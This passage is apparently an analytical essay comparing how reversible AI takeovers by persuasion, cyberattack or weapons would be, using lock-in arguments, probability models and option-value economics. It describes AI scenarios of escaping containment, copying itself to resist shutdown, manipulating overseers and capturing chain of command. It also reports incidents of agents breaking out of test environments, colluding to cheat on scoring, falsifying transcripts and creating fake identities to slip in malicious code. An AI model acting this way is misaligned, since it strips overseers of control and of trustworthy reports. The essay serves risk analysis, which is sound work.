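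The institution would then need AI systems motivated to pursue the goal. Nobody yet knows how to align advanced AI reliably, but Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think lock-in requires solving only a fairly easy version of the problem. Human-level systems would be good enough, and they wouldn't have to outperform unaligned ones, because a dominant institution could ban those. They could also get unusual cases slightly wrong. These systems would do all the work the institution depends on, so it could survive without human soldiers or staff.

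These systems would have to keep learning about the world, which might slowly change their goals. To prevent this, the institution could regularly reset them to an earlier, well-tested state. For an important decision, it could start several fresh copies of the original mind, explain the situation to each in a different order, and have them compare their conclusions. MacAskill compares this to letting the US Supreme Court summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton. Other systems could supervise the ones that had learned the most and test their loyalty in simulated emergencies. If an argument kept unsettling the systems, the institution could prevent them from hearing it. In the extreme case, it could halt progress in philosophy.

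The last requirement is to survive disasters and enemies. Toby Ord estimates the natural existential risk to humanity at around 1 in 10,000 per century. AI systems would be safer still, because they don't catch diseases and could run on nuclear power if dust from an asteroid or a volcano blocked out the sun. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume that the institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance, which would let it build far more loyal AIs than there are people. It could assign one to watch each person, but it would probably need much less surveillance than that. Stopping anyone from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival of similar strength or escaping into space might be enough.

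They consider the arguments about storing information and resisting disruption solid, but are less sure about alignment and drift, where they can't rule out every source of change. They are most confident about a civilisation that stays on Earth for millions of years and accepts complete stagnation. Leaving aside an encounter with aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years.

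The argument doesn't fully apply to a takeover by a misaligned AI, a case that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman deliberately leave aside. The adviser already has the goals it wants to preserve, so it could copy itself instead of building a loyal AI from scratch. But its copies might drift as they learned, and it would have to solve its own alignment problem before it could trust a more capable successor. An adviser trusted in only one country would also lack the worldwide dominance that the argument assumes. MacAskill thinks a country could still lock in a system within its own borders, and that this could last indefinitely if the country later dominated the world or kept a stable share of power.

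### Locked institutions and locked values

Ord defines lock-in roughly as a state that nobody is able to leave, in which key features of civilisation become "almost impossible to change". Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman instead count a feature as locked in at a certain time if there was notable uncertainty beforehand about how it would turn out in the long run, and far fewer outcomes have a real chance afterwards. MacAskill favours their definition because it covers rulers who could change society but never will. It also covers a public that is free to vote out its AI adviser every four years but predictably never does.

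Institutions and values can become fixed separately. Institutional lock-in fixes the rules and who enforces them, so people might hate an AI-enforced constitution but be unable to change it. Value lock-in fixes what people want. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define its global form as a state in which all powerful actors hold values from a much narrower range than before and are very unlikely to adopt others. People might then have the legal right to remove the AI but not want to remove it.

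*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how institutions could become fixed without a conquest. Advanced AI might let countries make promises they could never break, including a treaty that founds a world government. If that government had permanently loyal AI supporters and no competing states, its constitution might last for an extremely long time. Voters could approve such a treaty because a trusted adviser recommended it, and later find that they couldn't repeal it.

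Some lasting institutions could protect the chance of correction. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest one that resists every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. But after a persuasion-led takeover, the adviser may have its greatest influence over voting. An institution that only voters could change would then leave the adviser safe for as long as the adviser could keep voters' support.

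Partial corrections may also fail because values and institutions support each other. *Position* (2026), a paper about which values AI should promote, calls them a "joint equilibrium" and notes that some values have outlived the institutions that produced them. So removing an AI adviser from government might not remove the habit of deferring to it, and voters with that habit might bring it back. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) finds a similar problem in a mathematical model where institutions influence users, users influence AI and AI influences institutions. Each cycle slows change further, and the result may be harder to escape than one person's fixed habits. The risk is greater in social networks where a few people have very many connections, because values that become fixed in those people spread to the rest. A persuasive AI could reach much of a population by concentrating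 on them.

### Ideologies that stop changing

In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Barnes explains how AI could help lock in values even if no AI were seeking power. People generally want to preserve their ideologies and pass them on, and the ideologies that encourage this most tend to grow. At present, their growth is limited because children absorb only some of their parents' beliefs, converts lose interest, and false ideas are at some disadvantage. Persuasive AI could weaken these limits, so that an ideology's success would depend more on how aggressively it spread and less on whether it was true.

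Small improvements in transmission compound over generations. If 80% of each generation keeps its parents' ideology, only about 11% of families will have held it without a break after ten generations. At 99%, about 90% will have. These figures are invented, but they show why Barnes worries about reliable transmission as well as dramatic conversions.

Her most pessimistic scenario takes about ten years. AI tutors teach children the views that their parents or their government prefer. Parents worry that other people's AIs will manipulate their children, so they allow only content that matches their own beliefs, and demand grows for technology that locks beliefs in place "to prevent misinformation". Companies fight regulation through their companion bots, which make users feel sorry for an AI that is afraid of being modified or shut down. That sympathy would turn people against modifying AIs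 or shutting them down, which correction requires.

Barnes has several doubts about this. Evolution should have made people fairly good at resisting manipulation, most past alarms about declining public reasoning seem wrong to her, and people often profess absurd beliefs to show loyalty to a group without really acting on them. The number of AIs would also matter. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) suggests that people's beliefs might come to depend almost entirely on which AI systems they use most. With several competing systems, society might split into camps that couldn't cooperate, but some camps would at least keep criticising the others' AIs, whereas with a single system there might be no critics left.

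MacAskill argues that value lock-in could go further, because designers can choose what AI systems want, and most of the beings that people create after AGI will probably be AI systems. Parents might eventually be able to choose their biological children's preferences too. A dictator with such a population would have little need for secret police, because its members "will have been designed to" endorse their leader. MacAskill thinks this form of dictatorship is much more likely after AGI than the usual picture of a population that secretly hates the regime.

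The first people to live under a newly trusted adviser would be those alive now, who were not designed. Their views could still change, as the experiments on correcting conspiracy beliefs show. Waiting for people to change their views would no longer help once designed successors outnumbered the existing public or held the important positions, because the adviser would have chosen how those successors think. If rulers lived indefinitely, new views could also no longer come to power through a ruler's death. MacAskill imagines a Stalin who had uploaded his mind in the 1950s and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.

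### Reasons to doubt that lock-in would last

MacAskill expects advanced technology to remove most of the problems that kept past rulers from holding power permanently. They died, couldn't choose their successors' values and kept meeting unexpected events. The simplest objection is that no government or ideology has ever been permanent, so an AI's rule wouldn't be either. He replies that past change doesn't rule out later permanence, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably before it settles.

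Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman make the same case by asking why past states fell. Foreign armies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years and the Aztec empire after about a century. Other rulers died and their successors chose differently, or fell because the army refused to defend them. New technologies such as the printing press spread new beliefs. A world government run by loyal AI would have no foreign enemies, ageing leaders or human soldiers. This is a reasonable answer to the argument from history, but it assumes the AI has already escaped all these dangers. An AI adviser that had just won over one government would still face most of them.

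In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, his 2022 review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, the economist Robin Hanson rejects much of the book's argument about value lock-in. He points out that immortality is not enough to keep values stable. Firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values often change greatly, and old software keeps breaking even though nothing limits its lifespan. Immortality is also not enough to take over the world, since many immortal beings could keep competing. Of the scenarios MacAskill mentions, only "foom", in which one AI quickly becomes far more capable than everyone else combined, seems even remotely adequate to Hanson, and he has long been sceptical of it.

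*AGI and Lock-in* cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg that supports Hanson on immortality. Sandberg found that ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years. But the paper's argument also relies on methods that a city can't use, such as resetting its officials to the state they were in when it appointed them, or asking a thousand copies of its founder whether a new policy is faithful to the old ones. Those methods might fail in ways nobody has thought of, but the history of firms and cities is little evidence of whether they would.

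Hanson's doubts about foom are a harder problem for lock-in, because lock-in needs a dominant power. Outside competition can undermine a regime even without a war. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mention Bryan Caplan's argument that Soviet party members lost faith in their own system partly because people elsewhere were obviously "richer and happier". A country that stayed independent of the AI could similarly show its neighbours what they were missing, and shelter people who wanted to tell them. This would help much less if every government used copies of the same adviser. MacAskill adds that if defending territory became much easier than attacking it, outsiders might be unable to intervene even without a world government.

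Hanson also points out that other civilisations might challenge any ruler of Earth in roughly a billion years. That is a fair objection to the word "forever", but Bostrom's estimate of how many people might yet live on Earth extends no further than that.

If an AI's power eventually collapsed, people wouldn't necessarily regain control. The AI's goals might drift into others that were no better for humanity, or a second AI might replace it. R could therefore be low even if the regime were unstable. Suppose a regime has a 1% chance of ending in any given year, but only one ending in ten returns control to people. It would last about a century on average, and R would be only 10%.

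Permanence matters because of how much of the future would be lost, so if people did regain control, even a very long delay might matter little. Ten thousand years is only 0.001% of a billion. Much therefore depends on whether "lock-in" means ten thousand years or the whole future, and on whether the people who regained control would still want most of what humanity could have achieved. Recovering those aims might be harder than regaining control if an AI had chosen what people learned for ten thousand years.

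Hanson's last objection is to MacAskill's proposed remedy, which is for humanity to spend a long time reflecting before it does anything irreversible, and to limit competition between values in the meantime. Hanson fears that a central power strong enough to arrange this could cause the lock-in it was meant to prevent. MacAskill acknowledges a "lock-in paradox" in his book, in which people must lock in some institutions to stop a more thorough lock-in of values. An agency with the power to remove AI advisers everywhere would pose the same risk, since an adviser that captured the agency could use it to remove its rivals.

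### Whether the original route still matters

Once lock-in is complete, R is zero however the AI gained power. An AI that began as a trusted adviser would by then have the same machines under its control and the same backup copies as one that had seized power by force, so people's earlier freedom to dismiss it would make no difference. A takeover by persuasion might still leave more people alive and more of their culture intact than a takeover by force. But their future would depend on the AI's goals, and it might have no use for people once it no longer needed their support.

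How an AI takes over matters mainly before lock-in, because it affects how quickly people can organise a correction and how much the AI still has to do to make its power permanent. Takeovers by cyberattack, weapons or persuasion may start with very different rates of correction and lock-in, but the differences can shrink as the AI gains new kinds of power. In the example where the correction rate halves every two years and lock-in takes 20 years on average, R is 39% on the day of the takeover. If neither correction nor lock-in has happened after ten years, R is under 2%, which is lower than the 5% assumed earlier for a takeover by weapons.

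## Whether cyber-led and weapons-led takeovers are harder to reverse

Until lock-in is complete, people's chance of undoing a takeover depends on what it has left them to work with. Persuasion seems to leave the most, since it can succeed without killing anyone or destroying anything. But each route to power can take very different forms, so the table splits each route in two and compares the results on the same points.

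| Form of takeover | What it destroys | How visible it is | Who still wants to resist | What correction needs | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion: a passing majority | Little at first | Low | The losing side, and later some of the majority | A free vote and independent information | The majority lasts until lock-in |
| Persuasion: a captured chain of command | Independent institutions | Low, because orders look lawful | Some citizens, few people in command | Soldiers and officials who change their minds | Permanent rule, perhaps extinction later |
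| Cyber: disabling sabotage | Equipment and services | High, but the culprit may be unclear | Almost everyone | Repairs, spare parts and manual operation | Many deaths as services collapse |
| Cyber: lasting control of key systems | Independent communications | Low until the AI uses its control | Almost everyone who finds out | Clean systems to replace the controlled ones | Permanent rule, perhaps extinction later |
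| Weapons: coercion | Lives and armed forces | Very high | Most of the population | Some way to disable or defeat the AI's forces | Permanent rule, perhaps extinction later |
| Weapons: extermination | Everyone | Very high, briefly | Nobody is left | Nothing would help | Immediate extinction |

The amount of destruction is a poor guide to whether people will be willing and able to reverse a takeover. A country may be determined to rebuild after sabotage wrecks its power grid. If an AI captures the chain of command instead, there may be no physical damage, but nobody may be in a position to object.

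### Weapons that exterminate and weapons that coerce

The usual ranking is clearly right about extermination. R is zero if everyone is dead, and even a very poor chance of recovering from a takeover won by persuasion is better than that.

Extermination would also be difficult. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, reports that he and two colleagues tested the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They only partly confirmed it. Even a war using every nuclear warhead would probably leave survivors who could rebuild. The team could not rule out extinction through engineered pandemics or deliberate heating of the climate, but thought both would be immensely hard to bring about and could not happen by accident. A disease that killed 99.99% of people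 would still leave more than 800,000, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species.

Whether such survivors could regain their future would depend on what happened to the AI. Vermeer's team lists the ability to keep running without human support as one of four things an AI would need to exterminate humanity. An AI that still relied on human engineers might destroy itself along with the society that trained them. The survivors would have suffered a far worse catastrophe than the contented subjects of an AI adviser, but they might have a better chance of governing themselves again.

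Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* replies that an AI could take control first and kill people later. Killing the population would then be easy, as past genocides show, and the AI would be in no hurry. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues take a similar view in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They think humanity could probably survive the misuse of AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, but consider permanent disempowerment by AI a greater and more irreversible risk. It would plausibly end in extinction, either because the AI wanted to prevent people from building rivals or as a side effect of its other goals.

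If they are right, any takeover could end in extinction, including one that began with a popular AI adviser. That would make persuasion-led takeovers harder to reverse than they first appear, but still easier than weapons-led ones, because if extinction came only after twenty years, people would have that long to stop it.

Coercion is a closer comparison. A conquered population knows what has happened to it and may want its independence back for a very long time. The Soviet Union annexed Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in 1940, and all three became independent again in 1991, as Soviet power collapsed. In terms of the four steps of correction, their people noticed at once and most never stopped wanting a reversal, but they lacked the means for half a century. An AI might not weaken as the Soviet Union did, which is why coercion has an R of only 5% in the earlier examples.

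A hostile population could also slow lock-in, but only while the AI still needs people to build its robots and run its power stations. Conquered workers can stall or refuse, while people who trust the AI will help. If refusal halves the rate of lock-in after a conquest in the race model, R rises from 5% to about 9.5%. If willing help also doubles the rate after a takeover by persuasion, R for that takeover falls from 16% to about 8.7%, which makes it slightly harder to reverse than the conquest.

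### Repairing systems and taking them back

The idea that people can recover from cyberattacks comes mostly from cases of sabotage. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) cites Stuxnet, a malicious program that reportedly damaged about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant and may have set back the country's nuclear programme. Engineers can replace centrifuges, but Stuxnet gave nobody power over Iran, so we can learn little from its aftermath about how a country would remove an AI that had taken power through its computers. Sabotage alone amounts to a takeover only if the threat of more sabotage makes a government obey, and backup generators and paper records weaken that threat.

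Lasting control is much harder to undo. An AI that wanted to avoid a shutdown could copy itself to many data centres, and Vox notes that stopping it might then mean switching off large parts of the internet. Governments could do that in principle, but it would also disrupt hospitals, banks and food distribution. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* warns that containment may fail if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects it. It adds that AI companies' safety frameworks contain no clear thresholds for starting an emergency response.

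A government would also have to know whom to fight. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which participants played senior US security officials facing a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The participants wanted very different and incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI. Many thought that if the culprit was an AI that had already spread as widely as in the scenario, an effective response "might be nearly impossible". So everyone could notice a cyberattack without realising that an AI takeover was behind it. In the four-step model, the chance of noticing (N) should therefore be the chance that people work out that an AI is responsible.

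Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues (2025) support the opposite ranking in *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*. They argue that developers can patch technical vulnerabilities, but that a drift in the values of the people responsible for safety is much trickier to reverse. That seems right if engineers still control the computers they are patching, but it is less convincing if the AI controls those computers and can undo the patch.

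### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity problems escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its own AI-assisted monitoring caught the intrusion. Staff fixed the flaw, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. They found no sign that the agents had tampered with public models, but were still checking whether the agents had reached customers' data. They used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days.

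This is good evidence that skilled defenders can quickly find and repair the damage from an AI's cyberattack while they still control their own systems. The staff also had a freely downloadable AI model that they could run on their own machines. They used it after the commercial models they tried first refused to help, because the safety filters could not distinguish investigators from attackers. People trying to undo a takeover might similarly need AI that works without the permission of the system they want to remove.

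OpenAI, the company best placed to switch the agents off, was much slower to understand what had happened. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose AI was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. It did not find evidence that its own agents were the attackers until 20 July, about a week after the attack peaked.

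The incident also doesn't show how hard it would be to remove an AI that wanted to stay. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated without permission and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seem to have wanted mainly to learn how the test was scored so they could cheat on it. They were not trying to keep control of Hugging Face's systems or govern anyone. Their activity wound down after many of their runs ended on 12 July, before OpenAI knew about the attack. The investigation did not examine a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which might have revealed more about persistence.

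Wijk and his colleagues also found small falsifications in about 7% of the agents' transcripts they evaluated. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They could still reconstruct the main events, but an AI seeking lasting power would have more reason to falsify records and more time to do it.

Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) calls the attack a warning shot and reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. One of the investigators writes in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that it might be the last warning. If later agents hide better, the known incidents will increasingly be the ones that agents hid badly, and an estimate of R based on them will be too high.

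### A passing majority and a captured chain of command

Persuasion varies in how reversible it is at least as much as hacking does. Suppose an AI wins an election for its preferred candidate by shifting a few per cent of voters, while the courts, the army and a large opposition remain independent. The shift may fade before the next election, and the opposition has a strong incentive to look for its cause. If each of the four steps of correction has a slightly better than 90% chance of success, R is about 70%.

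If the AI persuades the people who give orders, such as ministers, generals and police chiefs, it could stay in power even if the whole public turned against it. Protesters would face an army, much as they would after a conquest, but this army would believe it was defending the lawful government. Such a takeover could also happen too slowly to cause alarm. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* describes a related process, the gradual disempowerment of humanity, as possibly the hardest AI catastrophe to stop.

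A takeover enforced by an army of persuaded humans is easier to reverse in one respect than one enforced by machines, because the soldiers might change their minds. Suppose this doubles the chance of adequate means from the 10% assumed for coercion to 20%, and that coordination is 50% likely in both cases. If there is a 50% chance that enough people notice the takeover and a 50% chance that they then want to reverse it, R is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 2.5%, which is half the figure for coercion.

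The next table puts these values beside guesses for the other forms. All the figures are invented.

| Route | More reversible form | Less reversible form | Average R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Passing majority: 70% (one case in five) | Captured chain of command: 2.5% (four in five) | 16% |
| Cyber | Sabotage used as a threat: 50% (one in five) | Lasting control: 5% (four in five) | 14% |
| Weapons | Coercion: 5% (four in five) | Extermination: 0% (one in five) | 4% |

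The routes' averages differ by at most 12 points. The two forms of persuasion differ by 67.5 points and the two forms of cyber-led takeover by 45, so for these routes, knowing the form is much more useful than knowing the route. But both forms of weapons-led takeover are close to irreversible, so we can conclude that recovery is unlikely even without knowing the form.

These conclusions depend most on the R of 2.5% for a captured chain of command. If persuaded generals usually changed their minds, so that R for this form was 50%, the average for persuasion would rise to 54% and the usual ranking would hold by a wide margin. The experiments in which AI persuasion faded offer some support for this, but their participants had stopped talking to the AI, while most generals would still be talking to it. The ranking also holds for a passing majority on almost any assumptions, as long as the next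 election is free. People who think persuasion is easy to reverse may well have this case in mind.

### Takeovers that use several routes

An AI could also combine the routes compared so far. A few days after the Hugging Face incident became public, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident. It ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, the agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and created fake online identities to help win approval for it. Levy and colleagues report that vigilant people stopped the attempt. The Institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

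The agent tried persuasion because a person was blocking its technical aim. Levy and colleagues think research has neglected this sort of case because AI safety researchers concentrate on technical sabotage and social scientists on shifts in opinion. Protocols for controlling AI tend to assume that the human overseer is reliable. The scenarios Levy and colleagues describe include an AI that persuades a security analyst to suppress important alerts and one that persuades an engineer to approve vulnerable code. They also list military decision support and autonomous weapons among the settings where an AI's influence on people would be most dangerous. They point out that persuasion can backfire, because an overseer who sees through a bad argument may trust the AI less afterwards.

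Even extermination might depend on persuasion. Another of the four things Vermeer's team thinks an AI would need is the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing for long enough. Hacking can support persuasion in turn. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, notes that cyberattacks could expose personal information for use in blackmail. He is mainly concerned with catastrophes that arise without any AI seizing power, but his central claim, that interacting harms can be much worse together than the sum of their separate effects, applies here too. Anyone dividing the total among these harms has to avoid counting some of it twice.

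In one hypothetical case, a defence ministry adopts an AI adviser, and over three years its officers come to rely on it. On its advice, ministers let it manage the army's communications and then command a fleet of armed autonomous vehicles. In the fourth year, a court rules this arrangement unlawful. The adviser keeps the ruling from reaching most units, and its vehicles surround the court.

This takeover was persuasion-led, although it would count as weapons-led if takeovers were classified by their last step. The adviser needed no weapons to gain its position, because people gave it the communications and the vehicles. It already held decisive power by the time it used force.

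This mistake can have a very large effect on a ranking. Suppose, as before, that persuasion has a 4% chance of producing a takeover and weapons have a 1% chance, and that a takeover people undo still causes a loss of 0.05L. Suppose also that every captured chain of command ends the same way as this one.

| | Persuasion, counted by decisive step | Persuasion, counted by last step |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of takeover (P) | 4% | 0.8% |
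| Recovery probability (R) | 16% | 70% |
| Expected loss, including 0.05L for each takeover undone | about 0.034L | about 0.0027L |

Counting by the last step moves four-fifths of the cases to weapons, whose expected loss rises from about 0.01L to 0.041L. The cases still counted as persuasion are the passing majorities, so persuasion looks far more reversible. Its expected loss falls from well above that of weapons to far below it, although only the classification has changed. A record compiled this way would make takeovers by persuasion seem easy to undo, since any that became hard to undo would no longer count as persuasion.

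It would also be a mistake to call a takeover persuasion-led just because the AI tricked one clerk. Almost every plot involves deceiving somebody, so the other categories would be nearly empty. A reasonable test is how likely the AI would have been to succeed without people's cooperation. If it could easily have stolen the clerk's password instead, tricking the clerk made little difference.

The same test helps in choosing defences. Suppose the chain above has a 2% chance of happening. If officers never came to trust the adviser, it would have to hack its way in, and the chance would fall to 0.2%. Requiring a human crew in every vehicle would also reduce the chance to 0.2%. Each precaution alone would remove 1.8 percentage points of risk and should be credited with all 1.8 when its separate effect is compared with others. The two reductions can't be added together, because they would total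 3.6 points and the whole risk is only 2%.

Another option is to sort scenarios by outcome instead of route. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios in which people lose control of AI, of which 12 were concrete enough to compare. They grouped the 12 by outcome because most involved several mechanisms that they could not consistently separate. Four ended in extinction and one was classed as human manipulation. They then rated each scenario's severity and its persistence, meaning how difficult it is to interrupt the harm. They call loss of control "bounded" when the damage is great but people can still contain it, perhaps with great difficulty, and "strict" when it is maximally severe and permanent.

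Those two scales nearly separate L from R, as a ranking requires. But Stix and colleagues used economic damage to measure both and gave each scenario the same figure on both scales, so their graph can't show a catastrophe that is mild but permanent, or severe but brief. They also left human disempowerment out of scope because its effects are so uncertain. A permanent takeover that left people alive and the economy booming would score close to zero on both scales.

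## What keeping the option to correct is worth

Before any takeover, a government can still decide how much authority to give an AI adviser and whether to keep the power to take it back. Keeping that power means limiting the adviser's authority, so a sound adviser does less good. In the 1970s, economists studying land that nobody can restore after development worked out when such a loss is worth accepting.

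### Waiting when a choice is irreversible

Option value is the extra worth a choice has because it leaves later choices open and one may learn something before making them. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about an activity's environmental costs can be a reason to restrict it. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Planners who replace a forest's uncertain future value with its average will destroy forests too often, even if they don't mind risk, because they ignore the value of keeping a forest they couldn't get back while they can still build the road later.

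Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument with two periods. Let D be the future benefit of developing the land and V the future benefit of preserving it. Planners who have preserved the land and then learn both values can pick the larger. Planners who must decide beforehand can only pick the one that is larger on average. Option value is the difference,

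E[max(D, V)] − max(E[D], E[V]),

where E means the expected value. It is never negative, and it is zero if the planners learn nothing by waiting.

The same reasoning applies to a government deciding whether to hand its authority irrevocably to an AI adviser. Suppose the handover is worth 100 if the adviser is sound, which is 70% likely, and −200 if the adviser is manipulative, which is 30% likely. The expected value is 70 − 60 = 10, so a government that had to decide today would go ahead.

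Now suppose the government can wait and find out which kind of adviser it has before deciding. The delay reduces the gain from a sound adviser to 80, but the government will refuse a manipulative one and lose nothing. Waiting is therefore worth 0.7 × 80 = 56, or 46 more than accepting at once. If the government learned nothing while it waited, it would have to choose between refusing, worth 0, and accepting late, worth −4. Both are worse than accepting at once, which is worth 10.

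Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gives the rule of committing only when deferring loses more than the expected value of the information gained by waiting. In this example, deferring loses 14 on average, and the information saves 60. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, describes precaution against irreversible harm as paying a premium to freeze the status quo while information arrives. The premium is easily worth paying here because the invented loss is so large, but that isn't always the case. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* cites a study of forests in Costa Rica in which option value mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth.

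### When the adviser wins over its judges

The example so far assumes that officials find out the truth. But a manipulative adviser would spend the waiting period trying to persuade them that it is sound. If it succeeds, the government hands over its authority anyway. When the probability of success is m, waiting is worth 56 − 60m. The table also shows the results for an adviser that is 40% likely to be manipulative.

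| Choice | Value if 30% likely to be manipulative | Value if 40% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over authority now | 10 | −20 |
| Refuse permanently | 0 | 0 |
| Wait, with judges it never wins over | 56 | 48 |
| Wait, with judges it wins over half the time | 26 | 8 |
| Wait, with judges it wins over 80% of the time | 8 | −16 |
| Wait, with judges it always wins over | −4 | −32 |

If the chance of manipulation is 30%, waiting is better than handing over immediately only while m is below about 77%. This is a poor argument for haste, because handing over looks attractive only if one is already fairly confident in the adviser. If the chance of manipulation is 40%, a government with such unreliable judges should refuse outright.

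The negative values are consistent with Fisher's result that option value is never negative, because his result assumes that whoever makes the later choice still wants what the planner wanted. If the adviser has changed what the judges want or believe, the judges may use the option to do what the government was trying to avoid, in which case the government would have done better to rule out the option in advance.

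*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy that can adopt a powerful new technology one sector at a time. The technology may turn out to be disastrous, and some sectors may then be unable to switch back. The paper's example is language models in secondary schools, which might be impossible to withdraw even after it became clear that they harmed learning. Gradual adoption is best in this setting because it limits how many sectors are stuck if the disaster comes. Adoption should often be slower when the technology is improving faster, since the possible damage grows with its abilities.

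Acemoglu and Lensman assume that "no news is good news". As time passes without a disaster, society's belief μ that one is coming falls at the rate λμ(1 − μ), where λ is how quickly a coming disaster would show itself. Suppose officials start with a 30% belief that their adviser is manipulative and think that a manipulative one would give itself away at a rate of 0.5 a year. After four years with no sign of manipulation, their belief would fall to between 5% and 6%. But if the adviser is good at hiding and the true rate is 0.05 a year, their belief should still be 26%. The officials would be far too confident that the adviser is safe, and might hand over authority as a result.

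Gans (2024) makes a counterargument in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. If harms show up only when people use AI, people learn nothing about them by waiting, so faster adoption may be best as long as it is reversible. In his two-period model, if AI brings a benefit of 1 per period, harmful AI does damage of 3 per period, and the later period counts for 90% as much, full adoption is worthwhile up to about a 49% chance of harm when people can reverse it. When they can't, it is best only up to about 21%, and above that a smaller start is better.

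Gans has a good point about ordinary harms, such as bad medical advice, which people discover through use. An adviser's influence is different because relying on the adviser can make a reversible arrangement irreversible. Wider use would reveal more about the adviser, but it would also give the adviser more contact with the people who interpret that evidence.

A limited trial might get most of the benefit of both approaches. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models how firms adopt AI, distinguishes between committing, waiting and running a pilot, and finds that a pilot is valuable only if it improves the later decision. A trial of an AI adviser therefore needs evaluators who don't rely on the adviser and who get their information elsewhere. Suppose such a trial is slower, so that a sound adviser is worth only 70, but m falls from 80% to 20%. The trial is then worth 49 − 12 = 37, compared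 with 8 for the faster one.

### Whether anyone would use the option

A similar problem came up earlier in a debate about human extinction. Some people doubt that humanity's future will be good on balance, so they question whether preventing extinction is worthwhile. One reply is that survival keeps the choice open, because wiser descendants could decide not to settle space if they concluded that this would spread more suffering than happiness.

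Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, think this option is worth fairly little. To use it, descendants would need good enough values, a good enough understanding of what settling space would be like, and the willingness and coordination to give up settling space. People who met these conditions would probably settle space in a fairly good way anyway. Most of the harm would come in futures run by indifferent or malicious agents, including misaligned AI, and those agents wouldn't use the option.

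They illustrate this with four equally likely cases that combine two moral views with two kinds of future agents. Without the option, the cases are worth −100, −10, −5 and 100. The option raises the −10 to 0, because in that case good agents discover that settling space would be harmful and refrain. The average rises from −3.75 to −1.25, but the worst case, a future run by indifferent agents, stays at −100.

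*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, a post on the EA Forum, makes the same point about dystopias. If the inhabitants could reflect carefully and coordinate to end their civilisation, things would probably not have gone so badly. A commenter objects that the title is too broad, because the argument concerns preventing extinction and people might remember it as a case against keeping options open in general. The objection is fair, so anyone applying the argument to a takeover by persuasion should first check that it holds there.

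Dismissing an AI adviser is much less demanding than giving up space. It doesn't have to go against people's interests, and they might do it out of anger or a wish to govern themselves. A single court or election might be enough, whereas one group of settlers could defeat a decision to leave space alone. People would only have to judge the adviser about as well as they could have before it started influencing them, which doesn't require them to be wiser than people are now.

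The finding that the option is most likely to fail when people need it does carry over. In the example where a manipulative adviser wins over its judges 80% of the time, the judges are still right in 76% of all cases, because they are always right about a sound adviser. If they were equally accurate but their mistakes didn't depend on the kind of adviser, waiting would be worth about 28. It is worth only 8 because they make all their mistakes about the manipulative adviser, where each mistake means a loss of 200. A good record of judging harmless advisers is therefore very weak evidence about whether officials would dismiss a dangerous one.

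Another commenter on *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* says that the argument works best for someone keeping their own options open, and less well for someone leaving the choice to humanity, whose values may be very different from theirs. The commenter adds that even the individual case has problems, because people can lose their ideals or fall under corrupting influences. An official who insisted on the right to dismiss an AI may choose quite differently after taking its advice every day for three years.

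The argument from extinction therefore applies most strongly when the AI has used persuasion to change what people want or to take control of the chain of command, and only weakly when it has won just a temporary majority.

### Options that exist only on paper

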